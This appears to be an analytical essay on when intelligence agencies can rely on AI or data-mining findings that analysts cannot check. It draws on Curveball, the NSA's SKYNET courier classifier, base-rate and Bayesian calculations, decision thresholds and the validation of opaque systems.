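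Decision-makers can reasonably rely on reports they cannot check because they seldom receive a bare claim. David Morrison, a senior Canadian official, told a parliamentary committee that he never knows who a report comes from, but he does get a description of its reliability and of what the agency knows about the source. Sometimes he is also warned that the source may be trying to influence him. In the testimony, published on openparliament.ca, he said that intelligence reaches him with "grains of salt" already added.

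Somebody closer to the source has to add them. Morrison cannot question the source, but a case officer can. The comparison with machines is weaker because nobody in the chain can examine the pattern in the trading companies case or follow the system's steps. Unlike Morrison, the analyst who passes the finding on cannot rely on a handler who knows more. As a substitute, the agency could measure the system's error rates and attach them to each finding. The argument from delegation would then depend on the system's record, just as the argument for use does.

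Delegation may also have to stop at the final decision. INSS's *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* accepts machine speed in much of the work leading to a decision but keeps the decision itself with people, so that someone remains accountable for the use of force. That leaves open how much of the analysis people should do. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report that had no human author. If such a report went straight to an official like Morrison, no analyst would have treated its findings with skepticism first.

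### Curveball and the cost of trust

The obvious example of the danger of relying on intelligence that analysts cannot check is Curveball, an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany and who invented claims about mobile weapons factories in Iraq. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed his claims to the US Defense Department, which turned them into roughly 100 reports. The Germans did not let the CIA interview him before the war. CIA officers first questioned him in 2004, a year after the invasion, and the interview discredited his story.

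His case counts against the argument from delegation. Policymakers trusted the analysts, and the analysts trusted the collectors, who had not vetted him. Each step looked like ordinary reliance on a colleague who was closer to the facts.

The Curveball case supports the argument for refusal less than one might expect. Analysts could describe both the source and the reasoning, since an engineer said that he had worked on the factories and gave a detailed account of them. A rule against sources that analysts cannot describe would not have excluded him. An interview, evidence from other sources, or a frank warning to Colin Powell about the doubts might have kept his claims from being used. When analysts cannot check an AI finding, they may still be able to corroborate it with other evidence and report their doubts honestly.

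All 100 reports came from one man, though they looked like a large body of evidence. An AI system can repeat a mistake in the same way, and much faster. If it has merged two people's records into one, an analyst who counts each link through the false identity as a separate finding may count the same error dozens of times.

However, an agency cannot judge from one disastrous source how often unverified sources are right. An agency that had ignored all of them would have avoided Curveball but also lost an unknown number of true reports. It would need to know about those reports too before choosing a policy.

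### Whether surprise attacks come from missing patterns

The argument for using such findings is most appealing after a surprise attack, when it seems that a better search of the data might have given warning. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise on 6 October 1973, as Hamas did from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Machines that find more signs of an attack should help if analysts missed the signs, but it is less clear that they would help if analysts found the signs and misread them.

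In 1973, Israeli analysts' main mistake was in how they interpreted intelligence. According to Cooper (2024), in *AI and Intelligence Analysis*, Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt and Syria would not attack without each other, without missiles that could threaten Israeli airfields and cities, or without Soviet air defences to counter Israel's air force. Analysts called these assumptions the "conception" and interpreted new intelligence in light of them. They could see Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering, but mistook the preparations for exercises and defensive measures. Israel had also gone on alert that spring for an attack that never came.

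Cooper, a US Army intelligence officer, concludes that intelligence failures typically come from faulty analysis rather than too little collection. He also suggests that too much data contributed to the failures over Iraq and in 1973, and possibly in 2023. Iraq is an odd example, because so much depended on a single source, Curveball. The conception is better evidence for his view that fixed ideas cause failures.

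A machine might not have done better in 1973. An anomaly detector trained on years of Egyptian exercises might have rated another build-up as fairly normal. A language model trained on Israeli assessments would have learned the conception from them. Hughes and colleagues give a similar example of a system trained on past military intelligence that repeats old assessments instead of analysing the current situation. A tool that generated rival explanations might have been more useful, but only if someone had taken them seriously.

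The signs in 2023 were, if anything, more explicit. Israeli intelligence had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an assault more than a year earlier, but officers judged it beyond the group's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely resembled the plan, and a colonel dismissed the warning. On the night before the attack, the security services noticed Hamas operatives activating Israeli SIM cards, but this had happened before without an attack. An AI program could have spotted the SIM cards too, but that would not have settled what they meant. An officer who rejects a warning that an analyst can explain is also unlikely to accept an unexplained one from a program.

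Past inquiries have probably found too many failures of judgement and too few failures of search. After an attack, investigators know what to look for, and they search the files until they find the warnings that somebody ignored. A pattern that nobody noticed, spread over millions of records, is much harder to discover even in hindsight. The two cases above therefore do not show that missed patterns are rarely to blame. And sometimes analysts do lack the facts, as they did in 1990 when they underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme.

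### Using a finding only as a lead

The argument for refusal is that an agency must not use a finding its analysts cannot check to support an assessment, and the argument for use is that it must not ignore such a finding. An agency can satisfy both by treating the finding as a lead, using it only to decide where to look next.

Weissgold would probably agree. She objected to the black box, but she approved of AI that alerts analysts to new information, and she wanted systems to point out things analysts miss, such as an event that has never happened before. Hughes and colleagues likewise thought opaque systems might be valuable early in the process, although the people they consulted expected readable reporting to corroborate the results before a high-stakes decision.

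With the trading companies, the analyst might look up the owners in a company register, ask a partner service for customs records, and find out whether any human source knows the firms. If the customs records show that both companies imported missile parts under false descriptions, the analyst can base the assessment on those records instead of the AI finding, and can explain the records to a president.

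Analysts can also treat a finding as a hypothesis. The directive requires them to consider plausible alternatives, and they can consider one without knowing how a machine came up with it. They can reasonably test the possibility that these companies are working together against the evidence, as long as they do not count the machine's suggestion as evidence for it.

Leads can still distort an assessment. Suppose an analyst follows up 200 leads, all of them honest companies, and one honest company in fifty has customs records that look suspicious. About four will appear guilty. If the analyst writes about those four and omits the other 196, the reader will think the corroboration is much stronger than it is. The British requirement to keep an auditable record partly remedies this if the record includes the leads that the analyst could not corroborate.

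Hughes and colleagues note that corroborating AI output by hand could use up the time the system saved. A search that finds no corroboration may also prove little, since a competent arms network would try to stay out of customs records.

Sometimes no other source can confirm or refute a lead before the agency has to act. Suppose the system reports that the companies' last shipment leaves port tonight. The company register shows nothing unusual, the partner service will not answer until Monday, and no human source has heard of either firm. The agency must then decide, based only on the finding, whether to ask for the ship to be stopped or let it sail.

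## How likely a flagged pattern is to be true, and when to act on it

Whether to stop the ship depends on how likely the finding is to be true and on what the agency would gain or lose by acting on it. The agency can calculate the likelihood from the base rate, the hit rate and the false alarm rate. This assumes that it has error rates it can trust, and getting those is a separate problem.

### From error rates to the share of true flags

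In the fishing-boat example, only 16 of the classifier's 65 flags, about a quarter, were true. The classifier flagged 80 per cent of the smugglers and only 5 per cent of the harmless boats, but there were 49 harmless boats for every smuggler, so false flags outnumbered true ones.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Call the base rate b, the hit rate h and the false alarm rate f. In a population of N, the system flags N × b × h real cases and N × (1 − b) × f harmless ones. Dividing the real cases by all the flags cancels N:

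share of flags that are true = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a system searches the phone and travel records of 10 million people for the 100 who work for an arms network. It has a 90 per cent hit rate and a 0.1 per cent false alarm rate, which is far better than the boat classifier:

| | Targets | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 9,989,900 | about 9,989,910 |
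| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of about 10,090 flags are true, or 0.9 per cent. An analyst who hears that the system correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless people could easily, but mistakenly, assume that a flag is almost certainly correct. Raising the hit rate would barely help, since 99 per cent of flags would still be false even if the system caught all 100 targets. For half the flags to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million, less than a hundredth of its present level.

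Odds give the same answer and make it easier to add evidence later. Before the search, the odds that a given person is a target are 1 to 99,999. The system flags 90 per cent of targets and 0.1 per cent of harmless people, so it is 900 times as likely to flag a target. Multiplying the initial odds by 900 gives the odds that a flagged person is a target, about 1 to 111. This rule is Bayes' theorem, and the 900 is a likelihood ratio.

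A flag that is probably false can still be a good lead. Investigators would have to look into about 100,000 people for each target they found if they picked at random, but only about 112 if they picked from the flagged list. Even so, at a day's work per person, one analyst would need about 46 years to check the whole list.

### SKYNET's search for couriers

The NSA attempted a search on this scale in Pakistan with a programme called SKYNET, which was meant to find the couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The Intercept (2015), a news site, published slides about the programme from the documents Edward Snowden leaked.

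NSA's June 2012 presentation *SKYNET* describes a scan of about 55 million phone identifiers ("selectors") seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. The analysts turned each phone's metadata, such as call times and the towers it connected to, into 80 features. These included how much the owner travelled and how many calls came in each day. The analysts were looking for strangers who used their phones as couriers did, rather than tracing calls outward from known suspects.

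The agency had seven known couriers' phones to learn from. Its first method averaged the couriers' features and ranked other phones by how close they came to the average. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the better version of this method flagged 20 per cent of everyone else. A random forest did much better. It trains many decision trees on random portions of the data and combines their answers into a score. Each tree sorts phones by a series of yes-or-no questions.

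To test the forest, analysts held back each courier in turn, trained it on the other six and 100,000 random phones, and checked how that courier scored. They assumed the random phones were harmless. Later they added training examples by searching NSA reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

| Method | False alarm rate when missing half the couriers | Phones already under surveillance in top 500 | In top 100 |
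|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with numbers from reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

Across 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent means 99,000 false flags, and 0.008 per cent means 4,400. The share of true flags depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides do not give. If there were 1,000, the version with the lower rate would have caught 500, and about 10 per cent of its flags would have been true. With 100 couriers, the share falls to about 1 per cent.

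Even the error rates are uncertain. A system that finds four couriers out of seven could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent, and 0.008 per cent of 100,000 test phones is only eight phones. Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. The couriers the NSA had already found might well differ from those it had not. By choosing extra examples for their travel patterns, analysts may also have built their own idea of how a courier travels into the classifier.

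The NSA's analysts thought the 21 phones already under surveillance showed that they were "on the right track". Chance would have produced about one thirty-third as many, which is some evidence that the scores were meaningful. But the agency watches people for many reasons. The Intercept found that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". Some of the 21 may also have been the classifier's own training examples, if the phone numbers taken from NSA reports were already under surveillance and analysts left them in the population they ranked.

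### The journalist at the top of the list

Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received tapes from him, so his job could explain why his travel and calls resembled a courier's.

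A program that looks for people in contact with al-Qaeda's leaders should pick out a reporter who meets them, so Zaidan was not simply a false alarm. It would be a mistake to infer from his movements that he belonged to the group, but it isn't clear that the NSA did so. The presentation contains no evidence for the membership label, which probably came from an earlier file, since The Intercept noted that he already had a watch-list number.

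The larger dispute was over how the government used the scores. In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica reported that the programme might have mislabelled thousands of innocent Pakistanis, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). The United States was carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan, and Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, had said, "we kill people based on metadata".

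The estimates of 4,400 and 99,000 false flags assume that the agency set one threshold and treated everybody above it as a courier, but the slides show analysts looking at the top of a ranked list. A second NSA presentation, available in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), includes the courier models among many other signs, such as frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only receive calls. It describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates the results, and includes instructions for analysts to compare them with other known and suspected numbers. An agency would use a lead this way. The agency also had a reason to keep couriers alive, since the CIA had found bin Laden by tracking one.

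Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also called it unlikely that officials chose targets from the scores alone. It described metadata analysis as probably one of several sources, but noted that nobody outside the government could know how much weight officials gave it. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions.

Zaidan sued, alleging that SKYNET had put him on the "Kill List". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* describes this as the informal name for people the government considers proper targets for killing or capture. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed him from the case for lack of standing, according to the legal database Midpage, so his claim did not settle how the government had used the scores.

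### Jonas and Harper's case against data mining

Before the SKYNET slides, Jonas and Harper (2006) had argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that searches of this kind would not find terrorists. Jeff Jonas was an IBM engineer and Jim Harper a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They objected to searching a whole population for patterns thought to predict terrorism, but did not object to starting with a suspect and following the links to other people.

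One of their reasons was the lack of examples. Retailers can learn from millions of purchases, and banks from thousands of known frauds a year, but terrorist attacks are few and each is different. Searching for anomalies instead would flag people merely for being unusual, and terrorists could avoid detection by behaving normally.

Jonas and Harper's other reason was false alarms. They cited a calculation that a search with 99 per cent accuracy would flag about 3 million people in a US population of nearly 300 million. Investigating them would intrude on innocent people and take agents away from better leads. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA knew of two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory, and other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a credit card. They thought the government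 should have pursued those connections.

They also described how, shortly after the attacks, Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint, searched its records for people who fitted his profile of a terrorist, which included religion and ethnicity. His final list of 1,200 names included five of the 19 hijackers.

Jonas and Harper called this a false positive rate of more than 99 per cent, meaning the share of flags that were false. Asher's false alarm rate, the share of innocent people who were flagged, was about 0.0004 per cent, and hijackers were more than 60,000 times as common on his list as among Americans generally. Investigators could also have looked into 1,200 people fairly quickly. Jonas and Harper's better objection is that Asher made the list after the attack, when he knew who had carried it out and how, so his success does not show that he could have produced it on 10 September.

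### The replies

Kim Taipale, who ran a technology policy centre, addressed false flags in his testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepted that a single search for something very rare would produce mostly false flags, but said that real systems work in stages, with a quick first screen and more careful ones for whoever remains.

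Suppose a second stage in the invented case flags 90 per cent of the remaining targets and 1 per cent of the remaining harmless people. That would leave 81 targets and about 100 harmless people, raising the share of true flags from 0.9 per cent to 45 per cent. The two stages together would miss 19 of the 100 targets, though Taipale argued that analysts could recover some of them by following links from the targets already found.

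He answered the complaint about examples by proposing to look for preparations instead of attacks. Identity theft, weapons purchases and front businesses are much more common than attacks, so a program has more examples to learn from. His argument is stronger than Jonas and Harper's in the case of our two trading companies, since an agency may know of many earlier fronts. SKYNET, with its seven couriers, fits Jonas and Harper's description better.

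Taipale also drew on *Information Awareness* (2003), in which the computer scientists Jensen, Rattigan and Blau simulated a system that ranked people, used the connections between them and ran in repeated passes. They found that it could be much more accurate than a single search, but cautioned that their model was extremely simple and that they were neither defending nor attacking any actual system.

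In *Written Questions for Jim Harper* (Harper, 2007), Harper was asked whether he would worry less if agencies used data mining only to decide whom to investigate. He replied that his concerns already assumed this. He added that supporters of data mining had to show that it worked, and he said nobody had done so. Senator Arlen Specter had mentioned a Jordanian whom officials turned away at the US border in 2003, partly because of an automated screening system, and who later died in a car bombing in Baghdad. Harper said the system may have had little to do with the decision, because by another official's account the border officer simply doubted that the man would comply with his visa.

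A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, largely sided with the sceptics in 2008. According to Reason (2009), it concluded that automatically finding terrorists' digital tracks was not possible. A writer at SmartData Collective responded that every data mining technique produces false positives and should be judged by whether it does better than the alternatives. That is the right comparison, but neither side had the data to make it. Whether to act on a flag also depends heavily on what happens to the person flagged, since an investigation can mean ten minutes checking a company register or a year of surveillance.

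### What corroboration adds

Taipale's second stage works only if it does not repeat the first stage's mistakes, and the same is true of an analyst's search for other evidence.

In the invented case, the flagged list contains 90 targets and 10,000 harmless people, so a person on it has a 0.9 per cent chance of being a target. Suppose the analyst searches customs records, which the system never used, for imports under false descriptions. The search finds such records for 60 per cent of the targets and 3 per cent of the harmless people, so they are 20 times as common among the targets. That leaves 54 targets and 300 harmless people. A person with both a flag and a suspicious customs record has a 54 in 354 chance of being a target, or about 15 per cent.

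More than five in six of these people have done nothing wrong, although many analysts would find that combination convincing. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the chance of wrongdoing to 78 per cent, and a third would raise it to nearly 99 per cent.

The likelihood ratio of 20 would usually be an analyst's estimate. If the true figure were 5, the chance would be about 4 per cent, and if it were 50, about 31 per cent. An empty search would lower the chance only from 0.9 to about 0.4 per cent, because 40 per cent of the targets have clean customs records.

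### Sources that share their data

Suppose the analyst tries a second program instead of the customs records, with the same 90 per cent hit rate and 0.1 per cent false alarm rate as the first. If the two programs' errors were independent, a person flagged by both would have an 89 per cent chance of being a target.

But the second program reads the same phone records, so a travelling salesman who moves about like an arms buyer may fool both. What matters is how often the second program flags a harmless person *whom the first has already flagged*. In this table, it always agrees with the first about 81 of the 90 targets:

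| Share of the first program's false flags that the second repeats | Harmless people both flag | Chance that a person both flag is a target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 10 | 89% |
| 5% | 500 | 14% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 0.9% |

If the two programs share even one false flag in twenty, the second opinion loses most of its value. In the last row, the second program is as likely to agree when the first is wrong as when it is right, so its agreement is no evidence that a flag is true. An agency could validate both programs thoroughly and still miss this problem if it measured each one's error rates separately.

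A second flag from the same program isn't good confirmation of the first either, because the program is likely to repeat its errors. In 2003 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, warned that monthly screening with a 0.1 per cent error rate could wrongly identify as many as 3 million Americans a year. Jensen and colleagues objected that this figure treats each month's errors as largely independent. A person whose ordinary habits look suspicious in January will probably look suspicious in February, so the society's total may be up to ten times too high.

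It can be harder to see when human sources rely on the same data. Zaidan told The Intercept (*Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda*, 2015) that Syrian state television had also called him a member of al-Qaeda, soon after he reported from a rebel stronghold in 2012. Two hostile governments had apparently reached the same conclusion, but if both were reacting to his work as a journalist, the second accusation adds little evidence that the first was true.

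An analyst can look for shared causes by tracing each piece of evidence to its source. Customs officers who opened a crate probably did not rely on the phone records. But if they opened it because the agency had sent them the flagged names, their decision to search is not corroboration, although what they found inside may be.

### The threshold for acting

Even a correct probability does not tell an agency what to do. Let p be the chance that a person is a target, B the gain from acting if that is right, and C the loss from acting if it is wrong. Measure both against doing nothing. The expected result of acting is then

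p × B − (1 − p) × C

Detaining a flagged person does more good than harm on average when p, the probability that the person is a real arms buyer, is greater than C ÷ (B + C). If B, the good done by detaining a real arms buyer, is 10 and C, the harm done by detaining an innocent person, is 40, the threshold is 80 per cent. At 15 per cent, each detention would do about 32 units more harm than good on average, so the agency should not detain anyone on the flag and the customs record alone.

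If detaining a real buyer would prevent a catastrophe, B might be 1,000, and the threshold would fall to about 4 per cent. B already includes the harm that acting prevents, so adding the harm from missing a target would count the same harm twice. An agency that can imagine a catastrophe behind every flag can use this formula to justify acting on almost any of them, so its estimate of B deserves as much scrutiny as its estimate of p.

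The loss from acting wrongly is easy to underestimate because it falls mainly on people outside the agency. Zaidan feared that the label alone had put him in danger, since someone else might attack him and let the Americans take the blame. C can also change as the number of mistakes grows. Questioning one innocent person may do little damage, but questioning 10,000 could turn a region against the government.

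Lawyers have not agreed on how certain an attacker must be that a person is a lawful target. Just Security quotes the rule in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. In its manual at the time, the US Defense Department rejected any such legal presumption and asked commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had. Neither document gives the required certainty as a percentage.

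### What another check is worth

The agency can also investigate further before it decides. Suppose a surveillance team can watch each of the 354 people who have both a flag and a suspicious customs record. The check costs 0.5 per person, confirms 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the harmless people. It would confirm about 49 targets and 6 harmless people. A confirmed person would have an 89 per cent chance of being a target, which is above the 80 per cent threshold, so the agency would act.

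The average results per person are:

| Choice | Gain from targets | Loss from harmless people | Cost of check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1.53 | 33.90 | 0 | −32.37 |
| Drop the finding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then act only if confirmed | 1.37 | 0.68 | 0.50 | +0.19 |

The check is better than both alternatives, though not by much. It is the best option only when the starting chance is between about 13 and 96 per cent. Below that range, there are too few targets to justify the check and its mistakes, and above it the agency might as well act at once. The 15 per cent in this example is close to the bottom of the range. If the customs evidence were 15 times as likely for a target as for a non-target, instead of 20 times, the starting chance would be about 12 per cent, and the agency should drop the finding.

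Checking all 354 people produces a total gain of about 69 units, but to find them the analyst first had to search customs records for all 10,090 people on the list. If each search cost more than about 0.007 units, the searches would cost more than the checks gained. Harper's complaint about data mining as a source of leads is sound when following up the leads is expensive. But the same list of flags can be worth having when a computer can search the customs records for almost nothing.

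### When the check is unavailable, alerts the target or comes too late

Without the surveillance team, the agency should drop a finding that has a 15 per cent chance of being true, unless it can find a mild enough action. With B still at 10, a 15 per cent chance justifies acting if the loss from a mistake is below about 1.8. Asking a bank to report a person's transfers might meet that condition when an arrest would not, although a milder action usually achieves less and so lowers B as well.

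Besides taking the team's time, a check may alert the buyer, who could then flee, destroy documents or change telephones before anyone acts. In this example, the check is no longer worthwhile if it cuts the gain from a later arrest from 10 to less than about 8.6. An agency might then prefer a less accurate check that the target won't notice, such as a search of records it already holds.

A result that arrives after the deadline cannot change the decision, though it may help the agency judge the system's next finding. If the agency pays for the check even if the result is late, the check is worthwhile only when the chance of getting the answer in time is at least 72 per cent. Some military decisions must be made in seconds, which rules out most checks.

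The deadline for the trading companies' ship is tonight, and the partner service will not answer until Monday. The agency could ask the port to hold the ship for a safety inspection. If the delay would cost an honest owner a few days' fees, the finding can be much less likely to be true than it would have to be to justify seizing the cargo. But the inspection might warn the network, and a port cannot hold every ship that a program flags.

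## Relying on a system's record when its findings cannot be checked

The calculations about flagged phones and boats used given hit and false alarm rates. An agency can learn these rates only from the system's record on cases where the answer is known. If the record is good, an analyst might take it as a reason to believe a finding that nobody can check, much as people believe a thermometer they couldn't have built.

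### Trusting a process that is usually right

Philosophers call this idea reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but a good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good too.

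Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* and called the result computational reliabilism. On their view, people may believe what a simulation produces if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they cannot follow its steps. Unlike Goldman, they expect people to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They list four sources of such reasons:

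- tests that the program correctly carries out its model (verification) and that the model matches the world (validation);
- agreement among models built in different ways;
- the past successes and failures of the techniques involved;
- the knowledge of experts.

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own and give more weight to verification and validation. As an example of agreement, they cite two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that tracked individual people and one that moved groups between regions. The predicted timing of the peak was very similar in both, and the estimates of how many people the epidemic would reach differed by 5 to 10 per cent. But the researchers had given both simulations the same starting conditions, so the agreement could not have exposed a mistake in those conditions.

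Each reason needs its own support, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends. In intelligence it often ends with a person, such as the analyst who labelled the test images. If that analyst mistook decoys for launchers, a classifier that makes the same mistake will get a perfect score.

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) gives an example of a high score that justifies very little. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. Given one photograph from each group, the network scored the criminal higher about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had probably found some real difference between the two original sets of photographs.

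Durán argues that this still gives no reason to believe that a stranger is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, which a face does not show. He therefore judges reliability by more than accuracy, including whether the system's categories fit what experts know about the subject. An intelligence classifier could have the same fault as Wu and Zhang's. If its makers train it on people the agency has listed as couriers, it learns to predict the agency's listing decisions, including the bad ones.

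Durán also defines reliability as a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, and that range can be narrow. Alcorn and colleagues found in 2019 that an image classifier recognised a school bus and a motor scooter perfectly in ordinary poses. When they rotated the vehicles, it misclassified 97 per cent of the poses and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Duede (2022) argues that past reliability can never by itself justify relying on deep learning models, the many-layered neural networks behind most current AI. Even an agency that rejects this general claim would still need to know whether the case in front of it resembles the ones in the record.

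Even a very good record may not justify trust if the rare errors are grave. Humphreys, who defined epistemic opacity, raised this objection to reliabilism. Suppose a face-matching program has always picked the right suspect and then picks an innocent person. This one error hardly changes the program's error rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be serious enough to end our trust. In reply, Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) looks for conditions under which users should suspend, revise or override their trust.

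Part of the problem is the harm mistakes can do, which the threshold for acting already takes into account. If one grave error does 5,000 times as much harm as a correct finding does good, the agency should not act on the findings alone, even when the system is right 999 times in 1,000.

### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended accurate but opaque medical tools against critics who wanted doctors to use simpler models they could understand, even if those were less accurate. He argued that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood they are still unsure why it helps.

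Treatments with plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is poor, and he called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

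In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that this gives designers a reason to build the interpretable one. The reply has some force, since a tool that doctors ignore helps no patients, but it doesn't show that the doctors' preference is wise.

London attaches three conditions to this argument. Regulators should limit each system to the tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate. Researchers should compare it with ordinary care, in trials that measure what happens to patients, before doctors adopt it. Hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards.

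Some intelligence work could meet those conditions. Counting aircraft on an open airfield is a lot like reading medical scans, because there are thousands of similar images and people can establish the right answer for most of them. The case of the two trading companies is much less like medicine. An agency might know of a few dozen real procurement networks, and it probably found many of them because their members were careless. It may wait years to learn whether it was right about a new one. Arms buyers, unlike tumours, can also adapt when they learn what analysts are looking for, for example by changing their accountant. By London's standard, then, an agency could rely on the opaque aircraft counter but not yet on the opaque link analysis.

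### How to validate a system

Validation can be done badly at almost any stage, so the order of the work matters. For the fishing boats, it might go like this:

1. Define a right answer. Coastguards can establish whether a boat "carried undeclared weapons when it left port", but not whether it was "suspicious".
2. Collect boats with known answers that resemble those the system will meet in use. Summer tracks from one coast are a poor test for winter on another.
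3. Keep these boats out of the training data, since a system may have memorised the answers it trained on.
4. Have people establish the answers without seeing the system's output, which might influence them.
5. Fix the threshold, run the system once, and count its hits and false alarms.
6. Break the results down by type of case. A system that is right about 950 boats in 1,000 could be wrong about half of the 40 trawlers among them.
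7. Score the alternative, such as a coastguard officer's judgement, on the same boats.

The agency must then decide whether the measured accuracy is high enough and whether it will hold in actual use. No test can fully settle whether it will hold, because the record does not yet include the boats that matter most.

Running the system only once is hard because trying another version on the same cases counts as another run. Suppose developers try 20 versions on the same 30 cases, and every version has a true error rate of 5 per cent. Each has about a 21 per cent chance of getting all 30 right. If the versions' errors are unrelated, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The developers may honestly report that version as error-free, although it is no better than the other 19.

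### How many cases it takes

A perfect score on a small test leaves room for a lot of errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Testers commonly rule out any error rate that would make such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − e)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for small e gives

e ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 cases without an error, the true rate could still be about 10 per cent, and after 300 it could still be 1 per cent. If the system does make errors, the test has to be longer:

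| Errors in the test | Cases needed to rule out a rate above 10% | Above 1% | Above 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | about 6,300 |

The hit rate has to be tested on real cases and the false alarm rate on harmless ones. In the hypothetical search of 10 million people, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million for half the flags to be true. To show that it had, the agency would need to test the system on about 330,000 harmless people without one false flag. It could find that many people, but it would have to be sure they were harmless. The NSA simply assumed this about its 100,000 random Pakistani phones.

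The number of real cases is usually what limits testing. An agency needs about 30 known targets, all of them caught, to show that a system misses no more than one in ten. The NSA had seven known couriers. Even if SKYNET had caught all seven, it could still have been missing 35 per cent of couriers in general.

The formula also assumes the cases are independent. Three hundred photographs of the same ten launchers are closer to ten cases than to 300. A classifier that gets all of them right might still fail on about a quarter of other launchers.

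### When a good record misleads

If the coastguard boards only the 65 flagged boats, it finds 16 smugglers and doesn't learn about the four it missed. It knows what share of the flags were true but not the hit rate, and it might assume that the system catches every smuggler. Boarding some unflagged boats at random would help, but a random sample of 100 of the 935 would miss all four smugglers about 64 per cent of the time.

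Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome that goes into the record. A neural network trained on hospital data rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them. The network was right about patients who got that care, but a hospital that used its ratings to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people. Similarly, when an intelligence warning leads a government to arrest plotters, the arrests can change the outcome used to judge the warning.

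A system's record may also stop applying because conditions have changed. The Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, and it broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Durán explains that the rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software allowed, which had never happened on Ariane 4. During the Covid-19 pandemic, programs that had predicted product demand well became highly inaccurate when people suddenly bought hand gel and face masks. In both cases the software had not changed, so inspecting it for recent changes would not have revealed the problem.

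A system's successes can help make its record out of date, because opponents learn from them and deliberately change their behavior. In 1995 US satellites photographed India's preparations for a nuclear test, and American diplomats used the photographs to press India to call it off. India learned from this what the satellites could see. It concealed its preparations in 1998, and the tests that followed took US intelligence by surprise. An agency that stops a ship because of an AI finding may likewise teach the network using the ship what to avoid.

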